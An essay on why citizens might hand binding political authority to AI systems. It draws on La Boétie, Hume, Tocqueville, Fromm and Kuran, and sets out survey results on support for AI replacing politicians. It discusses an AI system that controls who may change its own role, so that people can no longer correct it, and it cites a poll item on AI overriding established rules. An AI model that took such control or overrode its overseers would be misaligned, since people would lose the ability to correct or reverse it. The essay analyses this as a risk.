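# Why publics might willingly hand political authority to AI systems

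## What it means to hand political authority to an AI system

Political authority is the claimed right to make decisions that bind everyone in a political community, and to have them obeyed. People exercise it as members of parliament, ministers, judges and councillors. An AI system is handed political authority when it gains the final say over some class of binding public decisions, which may be as narrow as parking fines or as wide as a national budget.

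The philosopher Ted Lechterman cites a survey by IE University in Spain in which 51% of Europeans backed replacing at least some human politicians with AI. It is much less clear what they were agreeing to, because "AI in government" can mean anything from a spreadsheet assistant to a ruler. A useful example is an AI system that sets a country's annual budget, deciding how much to spend on hospitals, pensions and the army.

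### Authority, power, influence and expertise

The budget system could matter without having political authority. If it forecasts tax revenue better than the treasury's economists do, it has expertise, and ministers have a reason to believe its forecasts. Philosophers call this theoretical authority; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor's judgment about a diagnosis. A practical authority, by contrast, gives people reasons to act. Robert Paul Wolff wrote in 1970, "To claim authority is to claim the right to be obeyed." The head of a hospital who thinks this year's allocation is foolish must still keep to it, because the duty depends on who issued the budget, not on whether the budget is wise.

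Influence is weaker than authority. A lobbyist or a newspaper may change what the finance minister wants to do, but the minister may ignore them. Power is the ability to get one's way, with or without any claim of right. A hacker who froze the treasury's payments would have a lot of power over the budget but no authority.

Much of the case for giving AI a role in government starts from expertise. If a system forecasts better than anyone, ministers should believe its forecasts, but the claim that they should also obey it needs a separate argument.

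### Five steps

The budget system's role could grow by stages.

| Step | What the AI system does | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | Writes several possible budgets | Compare them, rewrite them, choose |
| 2. Recommending | Names one budget as the best | Adopt it or not; nothing takes effect until they act |
| 3. Deciding with an override | Sets a budget that takes effect by default | Overrule it before a deadline |
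| 4. Deciding finally | Sets a budget that nobody may overrule | Repeal the law that gave the system this role |
| 5. Controlling the arrangement | Sets the budget and decides who may change its own role | Nothing lawful, unless the system agrees |

Drafting and recommending are assistance, because the system informs or advises people who still decide. Replacement, in which the system decides in place of elected or appointed people, begins with the override arrangement. Parliament can reject the system's budget in either case. But if parliament is deadlocked and does nothing, the system's budget becomes law under the override arrangement, whereas a recommendation would leave the country with no new budget.

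Actual uses of AI in budgeting are near the top of the table. Russia's finance ministry is running three pilot projects, according to Infox.ru's *Минфин готовит ИИ к полноценной работе в бюджетном процессе* (2026), which relays an interview with Olga Borisova of the Financial University in Moscow. An AI agent makes the first check of ministries' spending requests, other models forecast revenue, and a third project is meant to spot duplicate requests for extra money. People decide the unusual cases, which suggests that routine requests may pass the first check without close human review, but the system does not set the budget.

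People hand political authority to an AI system when its decisions become final. Until then, they keep the last word, at least formally. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher borrows terms from the debate on military drones to describe human control. A human may be "in the loop" (the machine acts only on command), "on the loop" (the machine acts alone but a person can override it) or "out of the loop". He adds that when a system works on factors too complex for people to follow, those in or on the loop may be unable to judge its decisions. For example, a finance committee with ten days to overrule a 3,000-page budget that none of its members can reconstruct has the legal power to override it but may be unable to use that power in practice.

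Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call this nominal oversight, and describe deference in governing decisions as "delegation by another name". They expect this deference to grow as systems improve, because officials will find it harder to justify overruling them. Their main example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated notices of welfare debts. Officials gradually removed human review of the notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. So authority can pass to a system without any formal declaration in law, while everyone involved still describes the system as an aid.

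The difference between deciding finally and controlling the arrangement appears only when people change their minds. A parliament that has given the system the final say cannot touch this year's budget, but it can repeal the law and take back next year's. Once the system also decides who may change its role, parliament loses that power. The system then controls who settles the budget as well as the budget itself, and there may never be a point at which anyone can correct a mistake. Engin and colleagues raise the same worry about far more modest systems, warning that decisions taken now can lock in technical architectures, or close off ways of contesting them, so that future publics cannot reverse the choice. Human constitutions have mild versions of this. Germany's puts a few principles beyond amendment, but it gives no single officeholder the right to decide who may amend the rest.

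Separating goals from means would only partly avoid the problem. Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* considers a system in which humans keep control over the direction and fundamental goals of society while AI forms policy. In the budget case, parliament might vote to cut child poverty and hold down the national debt, and the system would find a spending plan to meet those goals. This would still be a handover if nobody could overrule the plan, though a smaller one. And because the money will not cover both goals, whoever decides how much debt a given fall in child poverty is worth is also deciding something about goals.

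### What "willing" can mean

People can be willing to accept the budget system in at least three senses, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

People may express support in a survey for handing political authority to an AI system. This stated support requires them to give up nothing and doesn't transfer any authority, and the question often leaves the arrangement vague. Someone who tells IE University's pollsters that AI should replace some politicians may be picturing a system that parliament can overrule, or one that it can't, or may just be expressing dislike of politicians.

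A public may vote to hand authority to an AI system, in a referendum or by electing a party that promises to do so. A vote has consequences, so people have more reason to think before they cast one. The result also binds those who voted no. An election bundles the AI budget system with the rest of the winning party's programme, so the result is hard to read as a verdict on AI.

People may also go along with an arrangement they were never asked about. The budget arrives and they pay their taxes as before. Albania's government gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025 without putting the appointment to a popular vote. Going along may express approval, but it may equally express ignorance, boredom or the lack of any other option, and philosophers have long disputed whether it ever amounts to consent. Engin and colleagues write that when people have no practical means of understanding or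 shaping the arrangement, there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives".

### Two senses of legitimacy

Suppose that 80% of the country thinks the budget system has the right to set the budget. The system then has perceived legitimacy, which is a fact about people's attitudes. The sociologist Max Weber based his account of stable rule on perceived legitimacy, holding that every system of authority rests on a belief that gives its rulers prestige. Whether the system actually has the right to rule is a moral question that 80% approval does not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes the common view that enough acquiescence can make an authority effective without making it legitimate. A ruler might also have the right to rule and still be widely loathed.

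The literature uses "legitimate" both for authority that people accept and for authority that is rightful, which causes confusion. Many social scientists write "legitimate authority" for a government whose subjects accept it, where a political philosopher would write "de facto authority". Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't show that rule by AI would be rightful, though a philosopher who thinks that rightful rule depends on consent will want to know what people believe. Some theorists don't separate the two meanings so sharply. David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs. This requires more than people believing that the power is legitimate, but it doesn't require meeting a moral standard independent of their beliefs.

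Political scientists who study the European Union group the possible sources of an authority's rightfulness into three types, which Schmidt and Wood (2019) define concisely in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*.

- **Input legitimacy** comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them. The budget system would have some if voters had elected the parliament that chose its goals.
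- **Throughput legitimacy** comes from the quality of the process: whether it is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open. The system would have some if the treasury published its data and reasons, heard objections from ministries and unions before the budget took effect, and named an official who answered for errors.
- **Output legitimacy** comes from results. The system would have some if hospital waiting lists got shorter and the debt stayed affordable.

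In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt describes output as *for* the people, input as *by* them, and throughput as *with* them. Scholars often assume that good results (output) can make up for limited public participation (input), and vice versa. By contrast, Schmidt and Wood note that a good process (throughput) cannot make up for bad results or missing participation, though a bad process can taint both. So publishing the budget system's code, however thoroughly, would not give citizens a say in what the system is for.

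### Algocracy and technocracy

The usual name for rule by algorithm is algocracy. The sociologist A. Aneesh used it for a way of organising people in which algorithms steer them, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. Danaher also uses it broadly, for any system of governance in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do. He includes systems that people supervise and sets aside the scenario in which machines seize control. Lechterman, writing in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), uses the word more narrowly for "a political regime run by algorithms". A treasury whose staff see only the options that a drafting system shows them might already be algocratic in Danaher's sense, but it would not be in Lechterman's.

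Rule by AI has an appeal similar to that of technocracy, or rule by experts. Pallavi Aiyar, in The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), points out that both would draw their legitimacy from outcomes, whereas elected rulers draw theirs from winning a vote. But the experts in a technocracy are people. Economists on a panel that set the budget would be citizens who live under that budget. A court could question them, a newspaper could embarrass them, and other economists could usually follow their reasoning and say where it went wrong.

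Danaher thinks algocracy does worse on this last point. He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm shelves goods wherever there is room. Workers know the scheme's purpose and can see that it saves space, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Similarly, officials might know that a budgeting system aims at growth and low debt but be unable to say why it closed a particular hospital. Danaher thinks this threatens legitimacy, because legitimate procedures must let people take part in and understand them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply, argues that opacity alone does not make rule illegitimate. It argues that opacity delegitimises human rule because secretive rulers go on to violate rights and obligations, and that it is unclear whether algorithmic decision-makers are bound in the same way.

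### Who stands behind the system

It may be false to say that an AI sets the budget, even when no minister can overrule it. The company that trained the model can update it. A treasury official writes its instructions, and adding one line about favouring growth over equality could move billions. A cloud provider may be able to switch it off. If any of these parties can change next year's budget by changing the system, without asking anyone, then they have some of the final say, whatever authority the law gives the AI.

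Lechterman makes this point about a scheme by the physicist César Hidalgo, intended to remove politicians as middlemen by giving each citizen an AI agent that negotiates laws with everyone else's agents. Lechterman argues that the experts who design the algorithms would become "de facto kingmakers", and that the public would probably have to vote to authorise these experts, which brings representation back in. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the premise that AI is already part of political institutions, so the remaining question is how to engage with it and on whose terms.

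Danaher accepts that there are usually human elites behind an algorithm, but finds little reassurance in this. The elites may stop understanding their own system. If they do still understand it, the public has handed authority to a small group on the grounds that they know best, which is a form of rule with its own problems. Responsibility may also be spread among too many people. Engin and colleagues describe accountability being lost among the people who design, buy, deploy and oversee a system, each of whom can blame someone else.

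*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises the more radical objection that worrying about who controls AI misses the danger altogether, because autonomous AI has a kind of power that neither derives from the state nor needs its authorisation, and that changes good states as well as bad ones. This may prove right about some future systems, but it is a weak reason to stop asking who controls the budget system, since somebody wrote its instructions. The question of who receives the authority belongs in every discussion of a handover, even if the answer is sometimes a supplier and sometimes nobody who can be found.

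Now that the recipient is identified, three questions remain. Why would people who could refuse such an arrangement accept it? Would their acceptance, or good results, give the system a right to rule them? Could they take the authority back if they came to regret handing it over?

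## Voluntary servitude: why people obey rulers they could refuse

Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked in an essay around 1550 why entire nations obey tyrants whom they could bring down just by withdrawing their support. He called this obedience voluntary servitude. He died at 32 without publishing the essay, but Protestants trying to stir up rebellion printed it in the 1570s, and new French editions came out in 1789 and other years of unrest. Some philosophers now apply his idea to digital technology, though he was writing about human rulers.

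### One ruler, a million subjects

In La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (translated by Harry Kurz, 1942), the ruler has two eyes, two hands and one body, like everyone else. He needs other people's help to do anything more than they can. His subjects grow the crops he takes, send their sons to his wars and spy on each other for him.

La Boétie sets aside cases where force explains obedience. When war leaves a city in the hands of an armed clique, as it left Athens under the Thirty Tyrants, he finds the citizens' obedience sad but not surprising. He also rejects cowardice as an explanation. Two men, or perhaps ten, may obey one out of fear, but he thinks a million people who put up with one man must lack the desire to resist him.

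La Boétie says tyrants come to power by conquest, inheritance or election. Conquerors treat the people as prey, and heirs treat them as inherited slaves. An elected ruler should be more bearable, but once he has risen above everyone else he decides never to step down, and he usually tries to leave the position to his children. Those children are crueller than other tyrants because they have to stamp out a freedom that people still remember. La Boétie prefers none of the three, since they all rule in much the same way.

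The elected tyrant is the most relevant to a handover to AI, because people choose him. La Boétie describes how a people can come to rely on someone who has protected it with rare foresight, and then grant him special powers. This moves him from a position where he was doing good to one where he may do harm. The people of Syracuse, thinking only of the immediate danger, gave Dionysius command of their army during a war, and he came home and made himself king, then tyrant. Trusting a capable protector may be reasonable, but it is a mistake to reward good service with a power that nobody can take back. A public could make the same mistake with a forecasting system that had performed well for ten years.

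### Custom, gifts, awe and profit

La Boétie names custom as the first reason for voluntary servitude. The people who first live under a tyrant obey because he forces them to, but their children obey willingly because they have never known anything else. He compares these children to people born during a six-month night, who would not miss the sun unless someone told them about it.

Rulers also use entertainment and gifts to keep people obedient. When the Lydians of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of stationing an army, and La Boétie says he never had to fight them again. Roman rulers handed out wheat, wine and small coins, and the crowds cheered without noticing that their own money had paid for the gifts. The emperors also took the title Tribune of the People, which belonged to an office the Romans had created to protect ordinary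 citizens.

Awe also helps rulers win obedience. Assyrian kings hardly ever appeared in public, so that people would wonder whether they were more than human. La Boétie writes that their subjects submitted more easily the less they knew about them, and that some could hardly tell whether they had a king. Egyptian kings paraded with fire on their heads, and the ancients believed that King Pyrrhus's big toe could cure diseases of the spleen.

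La Boétie thought these methods work on the common people, but that "the mainspring and the secret of domination" is profit. Five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and the six hundred have six thousand under them who govern provinces and handle money. Further down, the chain includes hundreds of thousands and even millions, until tyranny seems profitable to almost as many people as would like to be free.

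The chain of dependents partly explains why people obey. If a hundred thousand people live off the tyrant, they have an obvious reason to obey him, and they can supply the force that controls everyone else. La Boétie makes this point when he writes that the despot subdues some of his subjects by means of others. The rest could still bring him down, but only if a great many of them stopped obeying at about the same time.

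La Boétie leaves this condition out of his remedy. He argues that if people stop supporting the tyrant, the tyrant will fall under his own weight, like a giant statue without its pedestal, and nobody will have to lay hands on him. La Boétie insists that this requires nothing except the wish to be free.

### Opinion, comfort and the flight from freedom

Two centuries later, David Hume began with the same puzzle, but without La Boétie's scorn for the people who obey. *Of the First Principles of Government* concludes that rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion", since force is always on the side of the governed. People may believe that a government is useful, which Hume calls opinion of interest, or that it has a right to its power and will respect property rights, which he calls opinion of right. Fear is secondary, because a tyrant can physically overpower few people by himself, and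 nobody would fear him without believing that others will obey him. Even a sultan who rules his subjects by force has to win over his guards.

Hume thought that a government's age always gives people the sense that it has a right to rule. An AI system that had only recently begun setting budgets would lack that support. Hume's scheme suggests it would have to rely on the belief that it governs at least as well as anything that could easily replace it, and a couple of bad budgets might destroy that belief.

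Alexis de Tocqueville, who travelled in the United States in the 1830s, expected democratic nations to face a gentler despotism than the one La Boétie described. *Democracy in America* describes a government that looks after people's security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns, until it has spared them "all the care of thinking". It seldom forces anyone to act, but it restricts everyone with small rules. Citizens want both to be led and to stay free, and elections let them feel they have both, because they can tell themselves that they chose their own guardians. Tocqueville greatly preferred this elected guardianship to rule by people who answer to nobody. But he doubted it would last, because he thought people who had lost the habit of governing themselves in small matters would choose their rulers badly.

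Tocqueville's guardian is a closer model for an AI system that people welcome than La Boétie's tyrant, because the guardian takes care of his subjects rather than robbing them. Tocqueville also observes that each citizen tolerates being controlled because the power belongs to the people at large rather than to a particular person or class. Since an AI system is not a person or a class either, voters who would hate to take orders from a rival party might mind taking them from an AI less, though this could change if they asked who writes its instructions.

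The German psychoanalyst Erich Fromm thought fascism made no real appeal to self-interest, so he looked for other reasons people supported it. *The Fear of Freedom* (Fromm, 1942) argues that millions of Germans had been as eager to give up their freedom as their fathers had been to fight for it. In Fromm's account, modern people had thrown off the Church, absolute monarchs and the fixed ties of older societies, but had also lost the security these provided, which left them isolated and anxious. They could reconnect with the world through love and work, or they could give up their freedom. One way to give it up was to merge with "somebody or something outside oneself" and borrow its strength. Fromm mentions dependence on institutions and nature as well as on other people, so people could submit in this way to something other than a human leader.

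Fromm's evidence doesn't fully support his thesis. He bases his account of these mechanisms on observations of individuals, including neurotic ones, and defends applying it to nations on the grounds that a group consists only of individuals. Even if that is right, studying a few people closely can't show how many Germans submitted eagerly and how many just kept quiet.

### When nobody can safely refuse alone

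The economist Timur Kuran argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide their dislike for as long as the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification, and because of it, people across a whole country may want the same change without ever finding out that the others do too.

Suppose ten officials run a tax office for a ruler they would all like to be rid of. He can punish one or two people who refuse his orders but could not cope with ten, so refusing gets safer as more people do it. Each official therefore waits for a certain number of colleagues to refuse first. Ana and Ben would each join after one refusal, Carla after two, and the other seven after three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls such a list a "threshold sequence". Nobody is willing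 to go first, so all ten obey even though they want the ruler gone.

Now Ana loses her temper over a fine and refuses on her own. Ben sees one refusal and joins her. Carla sees two and joins, then the colleague who was waiting for three, and so on until the whole office has stopped work. If Carla had been waiting for three refusals instead of two, the revolt would have ended with Ana and Ben, and the ruler would have punished them both. Nobody could have told the two offices apart beforehand. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* concludes from Kuran's theory that a revolution can surprise even those who take part in it, because people don't know each other's private wishes or thresholds.

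In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the idea to the revolutions of 1989. He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments so well that they misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising, and gave those governments an "aura of invincibility". Hiding one's views is also unpleasant, as Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview, so people have a reason to stop once they think it is safe.

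La Boétie had seen part of this. He wrote that under the Ottoman sultan the people who still loved freedom achieved nothing, however many there were, because they were "not known to one another". He considered this one obstacle among several, but in Kuran's theory it can be enough to keep people obedient, even if they all remember freedom, dislike the ruler's games and disbelieve his miracles.

These explanations predict different outcomes when the fear lifts. If people were hiding their views, support should vanish almost overnight, as it did in 1989, but if custom and gifts had won them over, some loyalty should outlive the ruler. La Boétie, citing Tacitus, reports that the Romans wore mourning for Nero, even though he could no longer harm or provide for them. But some of them may have mourned with the next emperor in mind, and after 1989 people who had been fairly content under communism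 had good reason to say that they had always opposed it. Even after a regime falls, it is hard to tell how much of its support was real.

### Consent, coercion and adaptive preference

La Boétie writes of a people that "gives consent to its own misery", but he means only that it keeps obeying. Consent in the stricter sense is an act of agreeing to give another person a right. Most of the subjects he describes never agreed to this, the exception being those who elected their tyrant.

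Coercion is harder to separate from voluntary servitude. A coerced person obeys because someone will punish her if she doesn't. Each of the ten officials in the tax office is coerced in this sense, but the group is not, because nobody could punish them if they all stopped. The group therefore obeys voluntarily, even though any one member may be unwilling. La Boétie seems to mistake the group's willingness for that of its members when he calls enslaved peoples stupid and blind to their own good.

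Philosophers use the term adaptive preference for a wish that has shrunk to fit what is available. La Boétie describes the process: "One never pines for what he has never known". Adaptive preference is one cause of voluntary servitude, but each can occur without the other. A man who governs a province for the tyrant's money serves voluntarily without having adapted his wishes. A prisoner who grows fond of a cell he cannot leave has adapted his wishes, but his confinement is not voluntary.

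The idea is also easy to abuse. La Boétie describes two Spartans who tell a Persian governor that he cannot advise them to serve the king because he has never experienced liberty. But La Boétie admits that the Spartans, like the Persian, spoke as they had been brought up to. Anyone who dismisses contentment with a master as a product of custom could therefore dismiss the love of freedom in the same way. La Boétie avoids this conclusion only by holding that freedom is natural to human beings, which someone content with her ruler need not accept.

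A treasury official might apply an AI system's budget every year without complaint for any of several reasons. If her managers would sack her for objecting, they are coercing her. She might think the budget is bad but wrongly assume that her colleagues admire it, which is Kuran's trap. If she joined after the last person who could draft a budget had retired, and can't imagine working without the system, her preference may have adapted. Or she might have compared the system carefully with the old method and found it better. She behaves the same way in each case, so we can learn very little about her reasons from her obedience alone.

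### How well the idea fits algorithms

Two French philosophers have compared La Boétie's causes with digital technology. Fourneret (2016), in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, deals mostly with smartphones, social networks and online services. Ménissier (2021), in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, covers networks and the algorithms that assist everyday action. There and in *La servitù volontaria nella società algoritmica*, Ménissier develops the hypothesis that such technology could be a modern version of the "misfortune" that La Boétie blamed for turning a natural love of freedom into willing subjection. Both philosophers argue from concepts and examples and don't measure how people behave. Neither focuses on a system that has the final say over a country's laws or budget, so each cause has to be checked separately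 to see whether it applies to handing political authority to AI.

Of La Boétie's explanations for obedience, custom applies best to AI. Fourneret thinks people are so used to digital tools that they can hardly do without them and no longer notice what the tools have changed. In one of his examples, a passenger using a car-sharing site feels free because she chose a cheaper journey, but she doesn't ask what led her to want the service or who buys the data about her way of life. For La Boétie, custom took hold as people born under a ruler replaced those who had known freedom. Staff turnover could have the same effect in a treasury that relied on AI, since after fifteen years few officials would remember setting a budget themselves. But La Boétie's first generation submitted to force, whereas the first users of an AI system would mostly have chosen it and would know what they had hoped to get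 from it.

The comparison with entertainments and gifts works better for phones than for governments. Ménissier writes that online networks aim to maximize each user's attention and comfort and avoid showing people anything that would shock their opinions, which he calls a kind of digital opium. Fourneret points to free services whose owners sell what they learn about the users. People who welcome these services are much like the Roman crowd that cheered for gifts bought with its own money. But a budget system offers no entertainment. It might offer quicker refunds and shorter hospital queues, but it would be odd to call those bait, since people pay taxes to get them.

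The opacity of AI is a partial counterpart to awe. Ménissier treats the "black box" effect, users' inability to see how a system works, as a basic condition for new forms of subjection, which resembles the Assyrians' obedience to kings they could not see. He also describes a process that La Boétie did not foresee. Because AI really is effective, institutions accept it as an expert and build it into their procedures, and the expert gradually becomes an authority. This is the most useful idea in either philosopher's work for understanding a handover, because it requires no trickery. It also shows a limit of the comparison with awe, since trust based on a good record is not superstition. Pyrrhus's toe presumably had no power to heal, whereas a forecast of tax revenue proves right or wrong within a year or so.

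La Boétie's chain of dependents only partly fits an AI budget system. Plenty of people could profit from such a system, including its supplier, the consultants who maintain it and ministers who would like to blame it for spending cuts. Fourneret finds similar beneficiaries around tracking technology, among them marketing companies and the police. But La Boétie's six thousand also served as the tyrant's eyes and hands. If software checked the claims and made the payments, the system would need far fewer people to run it, and the public might have less support to withdraw.

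Kuran's explanation also needs adjusting, because nobody in a democracy is arrested for criticising a budget model. But an official who overrules the system risks blame if she is wrong, while if she follows a bad recommendation she can point to the system. Ten officials might all go along with a budget they doubt, each waiting for a colleague to object first. Businesses can get stuck in a similar way. Fourneret says that a company practically has to adopt digital tools to survive its competitors, so a firm that gave them up alone would suffer even though no ruler was punishing it.

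The AI case most obviously lacks a tyrant. Fourneret himself warns against anachronism and says nobody should take technology companies for bloodthirsty despots. La Boétie wanted to know why people serve a man who plunders their homes and sends their children to be butchered. If a ruler does nothing of the kind, people's obedience may not need a special explanation.

### Whether convenience is servitude

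Perhaps much of what these writers call servitude is just convenience. A driver who follows a navigation app gets what she wants and can switch it off. Fourneret concedes that technology has real benefits, such as remote monitoring of patients with diabetes or heart failure and floor sensors that detect when an old person has fallen. He concludes that technology is a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both remedy and poison, and that the harm lies in how people use it. He proposes education that teaches critical thinking along with technical skill. This solution suits phones better than governments, because a citizen can't decide on her own how the national budget is used.

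People can be well treated without being free. *La transaction de la liberté et les nouvelles servitudes* recalls La Fontaine's fable in which a wolf meets a comfortable dog and is astonished to see its collar. The dog eats well, but someone else decides where it may go. La Boétie thought it a misfortune to depend even on a kind master, because he can turn cruel whenever he pleases. On this view, people are in servitude if their ruler could mistreat them and they could not stop him, however well he serves them. Political philosophers call this condition domination.

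Tocqueville would add that people who hand over a task for convenience can lose the ability to take it back. A parliament that relies on AI to draft its budgets, and no longer employs anyone who can, may need years to recover the skill.

The reply doesn't justify every use of the word "servitude". Someone who could delete an app and lose only a little time is a customer. A budget set by an AI would bind everyone, including people who dislike it, and no one could opt out alone, though they could repeal it together. As long as they can really do that, and still know how to govern without the system, calling their reliance on it servitude is an exaggeration.

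## How many people say they would accept rule by AI

Obedience is weak evidence of what people want, so pollsters have asked them directly whether they would accept AI in place of politicians. Stated support runs from 3.7% of an international online sample to 51% of Europeans and 75% of people in China. Countries differ, but most of the spread comes from pollsters asking about very different things, from a few AI seats in parliament to an AI that controls most public policy.

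### Replacing members of parliament

The best-known figures come from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019), which surveyed 2,576 adults online in eight European countries that January. When asked how they felt about letting an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country", 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands.

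The researchers did not mention politicians in the question or explain whether anyone could overrule the AI. But the university added a comparison with politicians in its press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, and the World Economic Forum repeated it in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* Someone who would let an AI make some important decisions does not necessarily prefer it to a politician.

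A year later, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) asked people about replacing politicians with digital avatars. Each citizen's avatar would be an AI system that worked out their political views from their emails, browsing history and social networks, then voted for them in parliament. The idea excited 23% of Europeans and worried 77%, while in China 61% found it exciting.

The 51% figure comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021*, a survey of 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. This time the researchers asked how people would feel about having fewer members in their national parliament and "giving those seats to an artificial intelligence algorithm", which would use their data "to maximise your interests". Support was 66% in Spain, 31% in the UK and 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were against.

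The surveys do not show that European support doubled in two years, because the 2021 question contained two proposals. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2022), the political scientist Pascal König warns that some people may have said yes because they wanted a smaller parliament, possibly out of discontent with politics.

The country results fit this explanation. Between 2019 and 2021, support stayed at 31% in the UK and hardly moved in the Netherlands (43% to 44%), but it rose from 28% to 59% in Italy and from 26% to 66% in Spain. The university had switched panel companies, which may account for some of the change. But Italians had also voted in a September 2020 referendum to cut their parliament by more than a third. An Italian who still wanted fewer politicians but had no opinion about AI could express that wish in the survey only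 by supporting the algorithm.

Only about a third of Europeans in the same survey would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or a work visa. It would be odd to trust an algorithm with the nation's laws but not with a visa application, so many of the 51% were probably responding to the part of the question about parliamentarians.

Even a sincere yes would not amount to support for a handover, because human members would keep the remaining seats and algorithms would need their votes to pass a law unless they held a majority. The university's press release was nevertheless titled *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*.

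### Giving an AI most policy decisions

Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 about something much closer to a real handover. The survey, conducted for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether, if "AI continues to improve", they would back a plan to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system make most public policy decisions instead (Washington Times, 2025).

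In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% of young voters supported giving AI government power, 49% opposed it and 10% were unsure. More were strongly opposed (35%) than strongly in favour (21%). When asked about specific powers, 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, including rights to speech, religious practice and property, and 35% would give an AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

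The Washington Times also reported that at least six in ten respondents opposed handing over these decisions. This is wrong for policy decisions, where 49% were opposed and only 59% were either opposed or unsure.

The sponsor had a political interest in finding high support. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute used the result to warn of an "AI strong man mentality" among younger Americans, and Rasmussen published it alongside a finding that most voters under 40 want a democratic socialist president. In the question, "If AI continues to improve" and "advanced" encourage people to imagine a system that works well, but "take power away" makes the loss plain and probably put some people off.

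The Rasmussen poll is the best evidence that a large minority would back handing national policy to AI, at least among likely voters under 40 in one country. Rasmussen did not tell respondents whether anyone could later reverse the decision.

### Thinking that AI would decide better

People can rate an AI's judgement highly and still not want it to rule them. The clearest evidence comes from the Global Dialogues, in which the Collective Intelligence Project has people answer questions online and vote on one another's ideas. For Round 9, the project recruited 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. And 65.8% thought AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided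 more accurately than humans.

These answers are consistent. Voters might expect an AI to write a better budget than the finance minister and still want the minister to decide, because they can vote the minister out. Participants gave a similar explanation, with at least 45% of every demographic group agreeing that humans should make the decision because humans are the ones it affects.

The 3.7% figure is the share of people who would choose rule by AI first, and the share who would put up with it could be much larger. The project asked people for their favourite arrangement, and about half (49.7%) chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, which is roughly what a mayor or a member of parliament does, but that doesn't mean more than nine in ten people refuse to accept elected representatives.

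Some other answers from Round 9 suggest that it is. 65.8% said they would never let an AI set the rules everyone lives under, so up to 34.2% might allow it in some circumstances, although this includes anyone who was unsure. 33% would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer meeting in person. The AI would then make some decisions, but under rules that people had written.

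The same organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, has published a much higher figure. *Democracy and AI* (2025), a review of its year, reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than "local elected representatives", but doesn't give the round or the exact question. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, says 37% think AI could decide better than government representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* gives 38% for Round 4, which had 1,052 participants. That article also contains a 58% figure, but for the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so.

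The review of the year also contains a figure of 28%, but for people who agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. So 58% and 28% appear in both places, attached to different questions. This may be a coincidence, someone may have confused the results, or a different round may have asked about local representatives and got a higher figure. Without knowing what question was asked, the 58% figure is weak evidence that most people think AI would govern better. The figure of about 37% is safer, because it has come up more than once.

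A choice between AI and politicians also leaves out the option of sharing a decision. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three studies of how much weight people in the UK would give AI in public decisions. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself. They didn't want to exclude it altogether, and thought it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content, so they might accept it for scheduling road repairs, for example, but not for writing abortion law.

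Other researchers have found the same preference for assistance over replacement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to be more supportive of AI when they think it adds to human abilities than when they think it replaces human judgement. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) found this gap in the UK and Japan, as König did in Germany.

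### The results side by side

The table first covers whether AI would make better decisions, then proposals for replacing politicians, and finally what role people want AI to have.

| What people were asked about | Source and date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives | Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | 1,103 people in 69 countries | 36.6% agreed |
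| Letting an AI make important decisions about running the country | IE University, January 2019 | 2,576 adults in 8 European countries | 25% in favour |
| AI avatars voting in parliament instead of politicians | IE University, 2020 | Adults in Europe, China, the US and Mexico | Europe: 23% excited; China: 61% |
| Fewer members of parliament, with an AI taking their seats | IE University, January 2021 | 2,769 adults in 11 countries | Europe: 51% in favour; China: 75% |
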